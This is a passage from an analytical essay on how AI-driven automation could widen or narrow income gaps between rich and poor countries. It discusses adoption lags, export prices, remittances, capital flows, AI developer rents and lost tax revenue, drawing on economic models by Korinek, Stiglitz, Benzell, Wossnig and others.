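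The lag is the only main input with much historical evidence. Latham-Proença takes the 18% from a simulation. He allows 15 years for automation in the leading economies because he thinks software could change within a few years, while factories, power supply and regulation would take about another decade. He says the number is tentative. He has no useful estimate of the share of tasks that machines will take over, and uses 100% to see what would follow if AI became that powerful. He also assumes that robots can do most physical work. If they can't, poorer countries could specialise in physical goods for export, and he accepts that his argument would then matter much less.

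Economists' forecasts imply a far smaller gap. Those surveyed by Karger and colleagues expected growth of roughly 3.5% a year after rapid AI progress. If AI raised growth to that rate from 2%, a ten-year lag would cost poorer countries about 14% of their income. A delay would very likely widen the gap if growth accelerated, but the fivefold figure depends on an extreme scenario.

Latham-Proença ends his calculation after 25 years and describes four possible futures from there:

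- **Plateau:** growth stays equally high everywhere, and the gap remains at about five.
- **Fade:** the boost to growth is temporary. Poorer countries are still growing fast when the leaders slow down, so the gap closes.
- **Singularity:** growth keeps accelerating and the gap keeps widening.
- **Convergence:** poorer countries grow faster than the leaders and catch up while growth is still high.

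He thinks poorer countries would catch up only if growth came mostly from ideas that anyone can copy, rather than from machines that have to be bought. It is easier to believe that the gap would fade in the long run, because Korinek and Suh found that scarce land and minerals eventually bring growth to a stop. But the gap could last for decades first, possibly beyond the lifetime of a worker who is 40 when it opens.

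### What the delay means for workers

The worker in Lilongwe keeps her job for as long as she costs less than the robot, so higher pay for the same output shortens the delay. If the robot's cost of $50,000 halves every three years, it takes about 14 years to fall to her $2,000 wage. If her pay rises to $8,000 in the meantime and she produces no more than before, the robot becomes cheaper after about eight years.

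Her income would meanwhile fall further behind incomes in Seattle, or at least behind those of Seattle's machine owners. Imports would partly make up for this if automated factories abroad sold electric cars and medicines so cheaply that she could buy ones she cannot afford now. But Coefficient Giving notes that people still need money to buy such goods, however impressive they are.

Average income is a poor guide to how a worker would do once automation arrived. The $22,000 average includes the income of machine owners, and workers could receive a very small part of the total. Latham-Proença does not model who owns the machines, and his figures also leave out trade and capital flows between countries.

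The delay also protects only workers whose employers face local costs. Call-centre staff in Manila work for foreign companies that can automate the work themselves. Those companies would compare the cost of the staff with the cost of a machine in their own country, so automation could reach these workers without any delay.

### Whether to shorten the delay

A government can shorten the lag by reducing the relative cost disadvantage. Because the lag depends on the logarithm of the disadvantage, halving the disadvantage shortens the lag by one halving time, or three years in the example, whether the disadvantage falls from 40 to 20 or from 10 to 5. Each year saved raises average income at the end of the period by about 17% in the central scenario, and by about 6% if machines take over only half of the remaining tasks.

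Automation needs electricity that is available, reliable and cheap. The World Bank and its partners aim to give 300 million people in Sub-Saharan Africa access to energy by 2030, according to the Bank's press release *AI Offers Lifeline to Developing Economies in an Era of Weak Growth* (2026). However, a basic household connection is not enough to run a factory.

Cheaper finance matters most for physical machines. A firm that borrows $200,000 to buy a robot pays $10,000 a year in interest at 5%, and $40,000 at 20%. Latham-Proença expects an AI boom to widen this gap by drawing capital towards the leading economies, where returns would be higher. Development banks could partly offset this by lending directly or guaranteeing private loans, though somebody would have to bear the loss if the investment failed.

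The World Bank advises developing countries to adopt existing AI tools first and then adapt them to local languages, data and working conditions. Adapting them often requires access to some computing power but not a national data centre. Only a few countries should then try to advance the technology by building their own frontier models. The biggest American AI companies will spend more than $750 billion on infrastructure in 2026, which exceeds the annual output of Argentina or Viet Nam.

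An AI tool can fail if it is not adapted to the place where it is used. A system that screened patients for eye damage from diabetes rejected more than 20% of the images nurses took, because the lighting in their clinics differed from that in its training images. In Nigeria, a medical tool trained on data from high-income countries recommended far too many laboratory tests. By contrast, an AI mathematics tutor in Ghana works by text message on basic phones and weak networks. Pupils who used it for two half-hour sessions a week gained nearly a year of learning in eight months, for about $5 each.

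The argument for faster adoption is that developing countries already look set to gain less from AI because they are slow to adopt it. In the World Bank's most optimistic scenario for the 2020s, AI adds 2.4 percentage points to annual growth in advanced economies but only 0.8 points in developing ones. The Bank expects AI to raise productivity more than twice as much in advanced economies as in developing ones, and attributes about two-thirds of the difference to wider adoption in advanced economies.

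But faster adoption would also displace workers sooner. The World Bank reports that generative AI has reduced job postings in India's most exposed white-collar occupations, particularly for entry-level workers. In an earlier report, the World Bank warns of "premature deprofessionalization", in which the supply of good office jobs stops growing before a country becomes rich. Some people who lost those jobs would return to farming or low-skilled services, which already have plenty of workers.

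Faster automation could also lower wages in a country with little machinery. In the example of an automating economy with ten units of machinery per worker, wages peaked when machines could do about 70% of tasks. With two units per worker, Korinek and Suh's equations imply that wages peak at about 42% and fall back to their starting level by 70%. A poor country that matched rich countries' level of automation without their stock of machinery could therefore lose most of the wage gains that come at lower levels of automation. Foreign investors might supply the missing machinery, though they would then own it.

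The World Bank recommends using AI mainly to make workers more productive, which it estimates AI could do in 16.2% of jobs in developing countries. This is good advice for the AI of 2026, but it would only delay job losses under full automation. Once machines could do every part of a nurse's job, for example, employers would no longer need nurses.

Governments have more reason to encourage automation where workers are scarce than where it would leave people without work. If a district has one doctor for 50,000 people, an AI model that diagnoses patients provides care they would otherwise go without and displaces hardly anybody. Subsidising robots to replace garment workers who have no other job to go to is much harder to defend, especially if the profit goes abroad. Electricity, internet access and basic schooling are worth paying for because people benefit from them even if advanced AI never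 arrives. They would also bring forward some unwelcome automation, but keeping a country short of electricity to protect jobs would do great harm.

### Whether the leaders could pull away for good

Some researchers think that an early lead in AI could become permanent. *Decisive Economic Advantage*, a RAND report by Sytsma (2026), cites Tom Davidson's argument that a country could dominate the world just by outgrowing the rest of it. Suppose a leader's economy is 50% larger than a rival's. At 3% growth, the rival is about 14 years behind. If both follow the same accelerating path until output doubles every two years, those 14 years contain seven doublings, and the leader's economy becomes 128 times as large as the rival's. This is the same scenario as Latham-Proença's singularity, but with a longer lag.

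Davidson's argument holds only under demanding conditions. Countries that trade with each other can grow as a bloc, so the leader would need more than half of world output to outgrow everyone else, and the United States has about a quarter. The leader would also have to stop other countries from copying its technology. That would take a large and well-coordinated effort, because American AI companies would want to sell their services abroad, where most of the world's factories and workers are. Those sales would make the leader richer but also help its customers catch up.

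How fast those customers could copy depends on the AI available to them. With models nearly as good as the leader's, they could take apart a new robot and redesign it roughly as fast as the leader invented it. With only human engineers, they might finish copying a robot long after it was obsolete. Davidson is unsure whether copying would be enough to hold the leader back, and thinks lasting dominance is most plausible if a group of allied countries keeps advanced AI from its rivals.

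Sytsma looks for conditions under which a lead grows by itself. In a "decisive economic advantage", economic feedback widens the gap until no policy available to the follower can close it. Three kinds of feedback can do this: wider use of AI generates experience that improves the AI, better AI encourages wider use, and the income from both pays for more chips and data centres.

Whether the gap widens depends on how this feedback compares with the forces that close it. Suppose that without this feedback, the leader's advantages in AI quality and in AI use would each shrink at a rate of 20% a year. If hardware is plentiful, the gap widens when the strength of learning from use, multiplied by the strength of better AI's effect on use, exceeds 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04. The follower therefore catches up if both strengths are 0.1 (a product of 0.01), but the gap widens if both are 0.3 (a product of 0.09).

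Sytsma ran thousands of simulations with different values for these strengths and for other unknowns. The follower caught up in only about 20% of them. The leader became at least 100 times richer than the follower within 20 years in 39% to 62% of them, depending on how long the initial head start lasted and how easily capital adjusted. In 96% of the simulations with a hundredfold gap, better AI directly sped up the next improvement in AI.

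These percentages are not probabilities. Sytsma drew the strength of self-reinforcement evenly from between −0.30 and 0.50. Progress is self-reinforcing at any value above zero, so about five-eighths of the simulations assumed it from the start. No historical evidence exists for the strength of the other feedback either, so Sytsma drew those values from deliberately wide ranges. Sytsma also notes that if catching up became easier as the gap grew, fewer leads would run away, and the gap in those cases would end up very large but finite.

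In the simulations, a follower has a reason to act early. In one test, the follower restricted the leader's chips and slowed its construction of infrastructure once the leader was five times richer. A medium-strength version of these measures prevented a hundredfold gap in 68% of cases without self-reinforcing progress, but only 6% of cases with it.

China and the United States might be able to take such measures against each other, but Malawi could not take them against either. Its best protection against permanent divergence is that AI companies compete for customers and some developers release open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. A leading country would have to stop both to keep its advantage.

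## How workers abroad lose or gain through trade and remittances

Workers in a poor country can lose income to automation long before employers there automate anything. Some make goods or write software for customers in richer countries. Others live partly on money from relatives abroad, or work for firms that need foreign investment. Automation in rich countries could reduce all of this income. It could also make imports cheaper and copper more expensive, so some countries would gain.

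### Why exports could lose their value

A country's terms of trade are the price of its exports relative to the price of its imports. Suppose a Bangladeshi factory sells 1,000 shirts at $5 each, enough to buy $5,000 of imported wheat and fuel. If automated factories elsewhere push the price of a shirt down to $4, the same shirts buy only $4,000 of imports. The factory is as productive as before, but the country is poorer unless wheat and fuel also become 20% cheaper.

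Korinek and Stiglitz (2021), in *Artificial Intelligence, Globalization, and Strategies for Economic Development*, work out when automation causes such a loss. In their model, a poor country that owns only unskilled labour exports labour-intensive parts, and rich countries combine them with capital to make finished goods. World output is

Y = K^α × L^(1 − α)

where K is capital, including skills, L is unskilled labour, and α is the share of income that goes to capital. The price of the poor country's exports, measured in finished goods, is what a unit of labour adds to output, or (1 − α)Y/L.

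Automation raises α, which affects the price of the poor country's exports in two opposite ways. Output rises because firms use plentiful capital in place of scarce labour, but labour receives a smaller share of that output. Suppose the world has two units of capital per worker, on a scale where automation becomes profitable at one unit. If α rises from one third to one half, output grows by 12%, but the export price falls by 16%. That loss already allows for cheaper imports, because the price is measured in the finished goods that the country buys. With ten units of capital per worker, the same change would raise output by 47% and the export price by 10%. For this change in α, the export price rises only if there are more than about 5.6 units of capital per worker.

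A country that owns some capital loses less. In the two-unit example, it gains overall if it has at least 46% of the world's average capital per worker. Korinek and Stiglitz think China's economy has changed enough for it to be among the winners.

A government can tax the winners to compensate the losers if both live in its country. But if an American factory owner gains and a Bangladeshi seamstress loses, the Bangladeshi government cannot tax the American to compensate her.

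More investment could eventually undo the loss. Korinek and Stiglitz show that workers gain in the long run if capital and labour are the only inputs and the return on capital goes back to its original level. But if land or minerals are scarce, their owners may take more than the whole gain, leaving wages permanently lower. In the extreme case of full automation, where machines are perfect substitutes for workers, all the long-run gains from higher productivity go to the owners of natural resources.

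### Lost factory orders

Automation can become profitable in the customer's country before it does in the exporter's. If a shirt costs $4 to sew in Vietnam and $1 to ship to the United States, the Vietnamese factory keeps its American customers until a machine in Texas can sew one for less than $5. To replace the workers in Vietnam, a machine there would have to sew one for less than $4.

The number of people this threatens depends on how many work in factories now. The FII Institute (2026), a Saudi foundation, puts manufacturing's share of employment at 22% in Vietnam, 16.1% in Mexico and 15.8% in Thailand, but 10.8% in South America and 7.4% in sub-Saharan Africa. It expects countries with large shares to face job losses like those in rich economies, and countries with small shares to lose few existing jobs.

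Countries with few factory jobs would lose a way to get rich. South Korea was once advised to specialise in rice, which it was then good at growing. It chose industry instead and, like much of East Asia, began with cheap goods that needed many workers. Korinek and Stiglitz note that these exports brought in foreign currency and tax revenue, created jobs, and helped firms learn to make more complex products. They expect that such exports will no longer be enough to drive a country's development, partly because work that firms can send abroad is often easier to automate.

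Africa needs new jobs more than any other region. *The Global Demographic Transition and Its Impact on Economic Power* (Benzell, Kotlikoff and Ye, 2026) uses UN projections in which the number of people aged 25 to 54 in sub-Saharan Africa, excluding South Africa, grows from 225 million in 2017 to 577 million in 2050. In China the number falls from 660 million to 459 million, which means many Chinese workers could retire without needing to be replaced.

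### Call centres and software

Services need no shipping, so a customer can switch from a foreign supplier to AI very quickly. *The Jagged Global Economy* (Murugan, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) cites the best measurement of AI in call centres, a study of productivity at a large centre. AI assistance raised the number of problems solved per hour by 15%, with larger gains for less experienced staff. With that gain, a centre with 1,000 agents would need only about 870 to handle the same number of calls, but it would still need all 1,000 if lower prices led clients to buy 15% more support.

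That calculation is a prediction, not a count of lost jobs. Murugan and colleagues also predict that a gain of this size, spread across the industry, would disrupt India and the Philippines more than most countries. The closest thing to a measured loss is the fall in Indian white-collar job postings that the World Bank reports. Postings show how many people firms want to hire, so they can fall without anyone losing a job. Murugan and colleagues accept that the data are still too limited to compare AI's effect on jobs or wages broadly across countries. To show that AI had destroyed outsourcing jobs in Manila or Nairobi, researchers would need payroll records and a way to rule out other causes, such as a client moving its contract to a cheaper city.

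In India, losing office and professional jobs would reduce total wages more than employment, because this work provides 14% of jobs but 30% of wages. If one in ten of these jobs disappeared, and the lost jobs paid the average for such work, employment would fall by 1.4% and total wages by 3%.

AI could also bring Indian software firms more business. If it halves the price of a $100,000 project and a client then orders three projects instead of one, the firm's revenue rises to $150,000. But a client that can direct AI agents itself may stop outsourcing. Firms that sell routine programming are most at risk, because it is easier to replace than knowledge of a client's business.

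### What the exposure studies measure

Two studies from 2026 estimate how much of each country's work AI or other machines could affect. Murugan and colleagues cover 141 countries. For each country, they average the scores that the International Labour Organization (ILO) gave to occupations, weighted by the number of people in each occupation. To produce the scores, ILO researchers had 1,640 workers judge how far machines could do 2,861 tasks, asked experts to review the answers, and trained a model to score the rest.

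Countries' exposure scores range from 0.14 in Burundi to 0.37 in Luxembourg. The share of people in white-collar jobs explains 91% of the variation between countries. In 91% of countries women are more exposed than men, mainly because more of them do office and sales work. The difference is large in the Philippines, where women score 0.30 and men 0.22.

The study gives an occupation the same score everywhere, so accountants in Burundi and Luxembourg count as equally exposed. In *Global Automation Atlas*, Garg, Crosta and Baier (2026) try to correct this by having a language model judge 18,797 work tasks separately for each of 124 economies, taking account of local conditions such as wages, equipment and digital records. In the Atlas, a task counts as exposed if current technology, including robots and ordinary software, could take over a meaningful part of it at an acceptable cost.

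By this measure, exposure ranges from 3.3% of tasks in South Sudan to 61.6% in China. In low-income countries, 43% of the judgements would change from "not exposed" to "exposed" if local conditions matched those in the United States. In every country, the tasks where technology would mainly replace labour outnumber those where it would mainly help workers.

The 61.6% figure for China is a share of tasks, not of jobs. Each task counts once, however many people do it, and a job usually contains many tasks. Neither study measures adoption, wages or employment, but the scores in both are related to actual AI use. Garg and colleagues' scores improved predictions of firms' AI use in 19 of 23 European countries, and countries that score higher in Murugan and colleagues' study use Claude and ChatGPT more. But Murugan and colleagues' score adds almost nothing to a prediction that already accounts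 for a country's income and its share of white-collar workers.

Both studies also leave out the danger to exporters. The Atlas may count sewing in Bangladesh as unexposed because a robot would not pay for itself there. A seamstress could still lose her job to a robot in the country that buys her shirts, where it would be profitable. For workers who serve foreign customers, a better measure would combine their tasks with the conditions in the customers' countries.

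### Money from relatives abroad

Remittances, the money that people working abroad send home, spread the effects of automation to countries with little AI. In 2024 Tajikistan received $6.8 billion in remittances, equal to 47.9% of its GDP. In 2021, an estimated 79% or so of its remittances came from Russia. If Tajiks abroad sent home a fifth less, their families would lose an amount equal to almost 10% of the country's GDP.

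Murugan and colleagues add this dependence to their exposure scores. Without remittances, Tajikistan scores 0.22, higher than only 21% of countries, while Russia scores 0.30 and Germany 0.33. Including remittances raises Tajikistan's score to 0.30, level with Russia's. The direction of this change is more convincing than its size, since a simple average that gave remittances 48% of the weight would come to about 0.26. Of the 19 countries where remittances exceed a tenth of GDP, 18 become more exposed. Honduras, Guatemala and El Salvador are among the countries with the most at stake, because remittances equal about a quarter of their GDP and come mostly from the United States.

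A larger problem with the Tajik figure is that it assumes migrants are as exposed to AI as the average worker in Russia, a group that includes bankers and civil servants. A chatbot is much less likely to replace a Tajik bricklayer in Moscow than a Russian accountant. Ageing rich countries will also need more carers, and Korinek and Stiglitz expect many of those jobs to remain for some time.

Migrants could earn less even before robots can lay bricks, because former office workers might crowd into building and care work, as displaced workers do in Korinek and Suh's model. Under full automation, robots would do that work too, so employers would have no economic reason to hire migrants.

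### Capital that goes to the machines

Automation can also reduce wages abroad by drawing investment away. Suppose extending a Kenyan factory would earn 6% a year. Investors will fund the extension if they can get only 3% elsewhere, but not if American data centres and robots earn 7%. Without the extension, the factory's workers have less equipment and produce less than they would have with it, so their pay is lower.

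*Simulating the Global Effect of Transformative AI* (Benzell and Ye, 2024) models automation in 17 regions that together contain almost the whole world economy. Firms in each region can keep their old production method or adopt one that uses more capital and less labour. The new method is profitable where labour is expensive and capital is cheap. In the simulation, it raises capital's share of American income from about 34% to 60% by 2060. American GDP in 2050 is more than 70% higher than if automation continued at its recent pace, while world GDP hardly changes.

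The later study by Benzell and colleagues updates the model with new population forecasts and gives these differences from the same kind of baseline:

| Region | First year of adoption | GDP in 2050 | GDP in 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 2018 | +90% | +115% |
| China | 2042 | −17% | +39% |
| Sub-Saharan Africa | After 2100, if ever | −20% | −23% |
| World | – | +2% | +23% |

The simulation starts in 2017, so the adoption years are useful mainly for their order. Western Europe adopts in 2022 and Russia in 2034. India, Brazil and the Middle East do not adopt this century. China adopts once its wages have risen enough.

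Most of Africa's loss comes from the higher price of capital. By 2050, the world interest rate is 7.4% instead of 2.8%, because firms in the adopting regions want to invest more and people there save less, expecting higher incomes. Capital receives about 28% of income in sub-Saharan Africa in this model. If equipment wears out by 5% a year, the higher interest rate alone would nearly halve the amount of capital that African firms find worth using and lower their output by about 16%. Labour's share of income there stays the same, so wages fall roughly in line with output. African GDP still triples between 2017 and 2050, but it grows more slowly than it would have otherwise.

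In *Will the AI revolution cause a great divergence?*, Alonso, Berg and colleagues (2022) use a different model and reach a similar result. In their model, better robots help rich countries most because those countries already use more of them, and capital flows from poor countries to rich ones.

The higher interest rate also weakens Korinek and Stiglitz's reassurance about the long run, which depends on the return on capital falling back to its old level. In the simulation, the return is still about 6% in 2100, compared with 1.6% in the baseline. Higher returns do benefit people with savings. In the baseline, Chinese residents own $518 trillion of assets in 2050, but China uses only $308 trillion of capital. The rest is invested abroad, so higher returns would make up for part of China's fall in GDP, while African workers with no savings would gain nothing from them.

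Workers in these simulations still receive 40% of American income, so the simulations do not represent full automation. The model also has only one product, so it leaves out lost export markets and cheaper imported goods. It assumes that sub-Saharan Africa's productivity never catches up with the leaders, even in the baseline, which makes adoption there less likely from the start. The model is good evidence that capital could leave poor countries, but the 20% figure is only a rough guide to how much those countries would lose.

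### When workers abroad would gain

Cheaper imports help most if a worker's own job is safe from foreign machines. For example, if import prices halved, a nurse in Nairobi who spends 30% of her pay on imported goods could buy the same things as before for 15% less. She would be better off unless her pay fell by more than that. Her pay is safer than a call-centre agent's because her work cannot be done from abroad, but it still depends on what the government and her patients can afford, which could fall if the country's exports collapsed.

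Demand for minerals, energy and equipment is already rising. The IMF (2026) reports that many emerging markets are gaining exports and foreign investment from AI spending, especially in energy and component manufacturing. Some assembly work is moving to India and South-East Asia. AI is therefore creating some factory work for now, though it may later eliminate that work. The IMF warns that these countries are also becoming more vulnerable to technological and political shocks, such as a sudden fall in demand for a particular chip.

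In 2021, Korinek and Stiglitz thought AI would probably reduce total demand for energy and materials by making their use more efficient, despite the electricity that data centres need. Oil exporters would then lose, as labour exporters would, while exporters of rare earth metals might do much better. If the whole economy ran on machines, though, growth would require enormous amounts of metal and power, so owners of scarce deposits would very likely gain, but miners might not. A copper mine with automated trucks can earn record profits while employing hardly anyone, and its workers would then benefit only if somebody shared the profits with them.

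Poor countries could also use AI to raise their own productivity. *The Global Impact of AI*, an IMF working paper by Cerutti, Garcia Pascual and colleagues (2025), estimates how much each region would gain by combining the share of jobs that AI could affect with an index of how ready each country is to use it. In the more optimistic of its two main cases, output after ten years is higher by 5.4% in the United States, 4.4% in the European Union and Switzerland, 3.5% in China and 2.7% in low-income countries. In the cautious case, the gains are about a third as large.

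Cerutti and colleagues write in their summary that advanced economies could gain more than twice as much as low-income countries, but in their regional figures the ratio is between 1.6 and 2. The gap grows if poor countries cannot get the technology. In a scenario where restrictions halve the productivity gains of low-income countries and of emerging markets other than China, the United States gains more than three times as much as low-income countries. Better schools, internet access and regulation in poorer countries would narrow the gap but probably not close it.

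The model also implies a modest fall in the real value of the dollar, because AI would make American services such as health care and education cheaper relative to those in other countries. American goods would then be more affordable in poor countries. But those countries' exports would be harder to sell, and a dollar sent to Honduras by a relative in the United States would buy a little less there.

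Low-income countries gain 2.7% in the model by Cerutti and colleagues, while sub-Saharan Africa loses 20% in the simulation by Benzell and colleagues. The forecasts differ mainly because they assume different kinds of technology. Cerutti and colleagues assume that AI makes existing workers and equipment more productive in every country, and they leave out unemployment. Benzell and colleagues assume technology that needs a lot of capital and is profitable only where labour is expensive. Much of the AI of 2026 is closer to the first kind, since a farmer in Malawi can get advice from a chatbot without buying a machine. Robots that sew shirts and lay bricks would be closer to the second.

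Full automation would go far beyond either model. Even in Cerutti and colleagues' optimistic case, AI adds only 2.4% to world productivity in ten years. If machines could do every task, AI advice would not protect workers whose customers could replace them with machines. Countries with scarce minerals or large investments abroad could still pay for imports, but a country with only labour to sell could charge no more for its exports than the cost of the machines that could replace its workers.

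## Where profits and tax revenue go when a country buys AI from abroad

A country that automates with imported AI may produce more but still lose income, because it replaces wages it could tax with fees paid to foreign developers.

### Following one payment

Suppose a law firm in Leeds employs a clerk at a total cost of £40,000 a year. Across the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, taxes and social contributions average 34.9% of the cost of employing someone, according to Windfall Trust's *A Progressive Global Corporate Tax For the Age of AI*. At that rate, the state receives about £14,000 and the clerk takes home about £26,000.

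The firm then replaces the clerk with an American developer's AI service for £25,000 a year. The fee reduces the firm's taxable profit, as her wage did. But she paid British tax on her wage, and the developer may pay none on the fee. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (Wossnig, 2026) points out that British customers of a company like OpenAI sign contracts with its Irish subsidiary or its American parent, so the income arises outside Britain.

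The law firm saves £15,000. If it keeps this as profit, corporation tax at 25% brings in £3,750, and the state is still about £10,000 a year worse off. If competition forces the firm to cut its prices instead, it pays no extra tax, though the state recovers some money through taxes on what its clients buy with the saving. The state also loses tax on the clerk's spending and may have to pay her benefits. If she finds another job at the same pay, most of these losses disappear and the country is probably better off, but she would be unlikely to find one under full automation.

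If the service costs the developer £10,000 to provide, including a normal profit, the other £15,000 of the fee is AI rent. Britain could tax that rent as profit if the developer were British. The rent goes to the developer's shareholders, who are mostly foreign unless British savers or the state have bought shares. The American government may not be able to tax all of it either, because multinationals often record profits in low-tax countries. T20 South Africa's *Taxing the AI revolution* cites an OECD estimate that this profit shifting costs governments up to $240 billion a year.

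Britain is poorly placed to make up for lost wage taxes with company taxes. It gets almost half of its tax revenue from income tax and national insurance and only about 11% from corporation tax, according to City AM's *OpenAI calls for ‘tax on automated labour’ as it sounds alarm*.

### A simulated country that imports its AI

Wossnig, a computer scientist at University College London, simulates an economy in which payments like this become normal. The model has four sectors: 2,000 households, firms, a government and the rest of the world. Every payment by one sector is received by another, so no money disappears from the accounts.

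People do routine work alongside robots and mental work alongside AI. At the start, machines do half the tasks in each kind of work. Their share rises to about 95% in routine work and 99% in mental work.

Robots and AI earn different kinds of income in the economic model. Any manufacturer can build more robots, so competition drives the net return on owning them towards zero. The same happens to the chips that run AI. But only the developer can sell its AI model, so it earns a rent, which Wossnig assumes is a quarter of the value added in mental work. Mental work produces about half of output, so the rent is about 13% of output.

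The assumption of a quarter draws on estimates that American firms' markups over the cost of producing one more unit rose from 21% in 1980 to about 61% in 2016. The estimates cover firms of every kind, and other economists dispute them. Wossnig calls the assumed quarter illustrative.

In the version meant to represent Britain, the government does not tax the rent, and 13.1% of output leaves the country each year. Corporation tax raises almost nothing, because firms deduct the fee and competition has removed most other profits. In an economy roughly the size of Britain's, with an output of £3 trillion, the rent would be about £390 billion a year. Output still grows as machines take over tasks, so losing 13% of it would not make Britain 13% poorer than it is today.

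The developer's owners use the rent to buy British assets. If a country's capital stock is worth five years of output, 13% of output is enough to buy 2.6% of that stock each year. In the simulation, the foreign-owned share of the capital stock climbs towards 80% while AI is spreading, then settles at about 70%.

In a host country, where the AI's owners are residents, as in the United States, the rent stays in the country but wealth becomes more unequal. In Wossnig's model of this case, foreign ownership stays flat. The Gini coefficient, which is 0 if everyone has the same wealth and 1 if one person has all of it, is 0.60, compared with 0.54 in the importing country. The richest tenth own 47% of wealth instead of 44%. The richest 1% own about 17% in both cases because the model divides the rent among shareholders in proportion to all the shares they hold. In reality, a small number of founders,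 employees and investors own most of the developers, so the model probably understates inequality in a host country.

A host government loses wage taxes too. Individual income and payroll taxes provided 84% of American federal revenue in 2024, according to the RAND report *Federal Revenue When AI Replaces Labor* (Price and Suresh, 2026). If a few dominant developers turned most of the lost wages into profit, the United States would have to roughly double its corporate tax rate to tax that profit as heavily as it taxes wages. The United States could do this by changing its own law, but Britain could double its corporation tax and still collect very little from a developer that records no profit there.

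### How much depends on the assumptions

The 70% figure depends on how the foreign owners spend the rent. The basic model has no trade in goods, so the owners can only buy British assets. In another version, they can take the rent home as goods, such as British cars or whisky. If they take all of it as goods, they end up owning none of the capital stock, but output is 25–30% lower than in the basic version because Britain has less left to invest.

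Wossnig thinks a realistic case lies about halfway between the two, since foreign investors in mature economies typically reinvest 40–60% of their income. But companies are more likely to pay out licence income than to reinvest it, so foreigners could own a smaller share of British assets than the halfway case implies.

Losing the assets might also matter less than it sounds. In the same simulation, British shares eventually earn a return of about zero or slightly less, because competition removes the profit from everything except the AI model. Foreigners who owned 70% of the capital would control British companies but earn hardly any extra income, so the yearly loss of the rent is the larger problem for British living standards.

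The rent could also grow. Wossnig tries several versions in which it does:

| Assumption about the rent | Rent as a share of output | Foreign share of the capital stock |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed share of mental work | 13% | About 70% |
| Developers raise their markup as customers come to depend on them | About 25% | 82% |
| Robots carry an equally large rent for the software that runs them | About 25% | Almost all |
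| Developers raise their markup and AI takes over a growing share of production | Nearly 50% | Almost all |

In the last case, companies run by AI might take customers from firms that employ people, instead of selling those firms a service. Wossnig considers a growing rent more likely than a fixed one, but the simulation cannot support that judgement because Wossnig chooses the size of the rent in every version. The model does support the narrower claim that a large rent will gradually transfer ownership abroad if foreigners keep and reinvest it. Whether the rent will be large depends on the market for AI.

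### Will developers keep earning a rent?

Some of the best-known developers currently earn no profit. OpenAI took in about $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 and had an adjusted operating loss of about $10.9 billion, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI's Adjusted Operating Loss Rises to About $10.9 Billion* (2026). The loss was larger than in the second quarter, even though revenue had grown by almost half.

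*OpenAI的高增长，踩刹车了* (roughly, "OpenAI's rapid growth hits the brakes"; 张, 2026) reports that OpenAI's gross margin, the share of revenue left after the direct cost of serving customers, fell from 42% in 2025 to 39% in early 2026. OpenAI therefore charges more than it spends running its service, but in the first quarter it spent nearly four times its gross profit on research. In July, under pressure from rivals that included the open-weight models Kimi K3 and DeepSeek, it began cutting prices, by 20% for one model and 80% for another. OpenAI does not expect to break even before 2029 or 2030.

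The £25,000 from Leeds goes abroad even if the developer makes a loss and spends it all on engineers and chips. But if the developer makes no profit, no government can collect tax on profits, and the owners have no surplus to buy British companies with.

Developers that are losing money now could still earn rents later. 张 reports that OpenAI has committed to about $665 billion of computing purchases by 2030, which very few companies could match. If only two or three developers survived, they might be able to raise prices again.

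Open-weight models would limit how far a closed model's developer can raise its price above its costs. Suppose the law firm can download a free model and run it for £10,000 a year, but has to spend another £3,000 correcting mistakes that the best closed model would not make. The closed model's developer then cannot charge more than £13,000. If its own costs are also £10,000, its rent falls from £15,000 to £3,000. Once a free model does the clerk's job well enough, the rent on that job disappears, even if the closed model is much better at mathematics.

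Many firms already use open-weight models. Wossnig reports that by early 2026 Chinese models led the download charts for open-weight models. One investor estimated that about four in five of the start-ups it saw using open-weight models were building on a Chinese one.

Running a model that anyone can download is the simplest way for an importing country to avoid paying rent to a foreign developer, and it needs no new tax. If a British data centre runs the model, its staff and owners also pay British tax. The country still has to import chips, and the developer can stop releasing new models at any time. But it cannot take back models already downloaded, so the country would fall behind gradually rather than lose its AI suddenly.

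Wossnig simulates competition that removes some or all of the rent. As competition increases, the foreign share of the capital stock falls from about 69% to almost zero. Workers' share of income barely changes, because the recovered money goes partly to wages and partly to the domestic owners of AI equipment. In Wossnig's simulations, taxes on the rent also reduce foreign ownership, and they raise revenue, whereas competition raises none because it leaves no rent to tax.

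The lack of revenue is less serious than it looks, because Wossnig's main measure covers only taxes on companies, robots and AI fees. British workers and owners also pay income tax on the income that competition keeps in Britain, and VAT when they spend it. However, Price and Suresh warn that if anyone could buy highly capable AI at cost, new suppliers with almost no profit margin could undercut many existing firms, which would then pay less corporate tax.

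The evidence from 2026 suggests that the rent on routine office work will be smaller than Wossnig assumes, because customers can switch to cheap models that are nearly as good. This evidence is less informative about work where being slightly better than a rival is worth a lot, such as designing drugs or trading shares. A few developers could earn large rents from that work for a long time.

An importing country can lose tax revenue even if the rent is zero. If competition cut the fee the law firm pays for AI to £10,000, the firm would save £30,000. Even if it kept all of that as taxable profit, the state would collect only £7,500, about half of what it used to collect on the clerk's wage.

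### What happens to public revenue

The Windfall Trust, a nonprofit that studies the economic effects of AI, has simulated this loss of tax revenue for an average OECD country over ten years. *When AI Grows the Economy but Shrinks the Tax Base*, by Ieong, Saputra and colleagues, describes three ways a government loses revenue. Income moves from wages to profits, which most governments tax less. Some of the profits go to foreign companies that the government cannot tax. Some of the gains reach consumers as lower prices or free services, which produce no taxable income.

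Across six scenarios from Ieong and colleagues, a government's total revenue over the decade ranges from roughly what it expected to 15% less. Including modest spending on support for displaced workers, the loss reaches 28% in the worst case. They do not offer these figures as predictions, and they expect results to differ widely between countries.

*AI, Automation, and Fiscal Pressure* (Bastani, Graetz and colleagues, 2026) presents a separate model of the European Union, in which foreign ownership accounts for much of the problem. EU countries tax labour income at an average of 37% and capital income at about 20%. In the main scenario, machines take over another 5% of all tasks in the private sector and 2.5% in public services, and output grows by 12%. The labour share falls by about 4.5 percentage points. Taxing that share of income at the capital rate, which is 17 points lower, costs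 governments about 0.8% of output.

If Europeans own the new machines and public services grow in line with demand, budget deficits rise by 0.87% of output in total. If foreigners own all the new machines and pay no European tax on the income, deficits rise by 2.9% of output, because governments lose the tax on the profits and on what the owners would have bought in Europe. If governments could tax the profits where the machines operate, the increase would be 0.8%.

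Ownership also determines whether growth can pay for existing public services. If governments provided exactly the same services as before, deficits would fall by 1.5% of output with European owners but rise by 2.9% with foreign owners, because residents' income would then grow only through higher wages.

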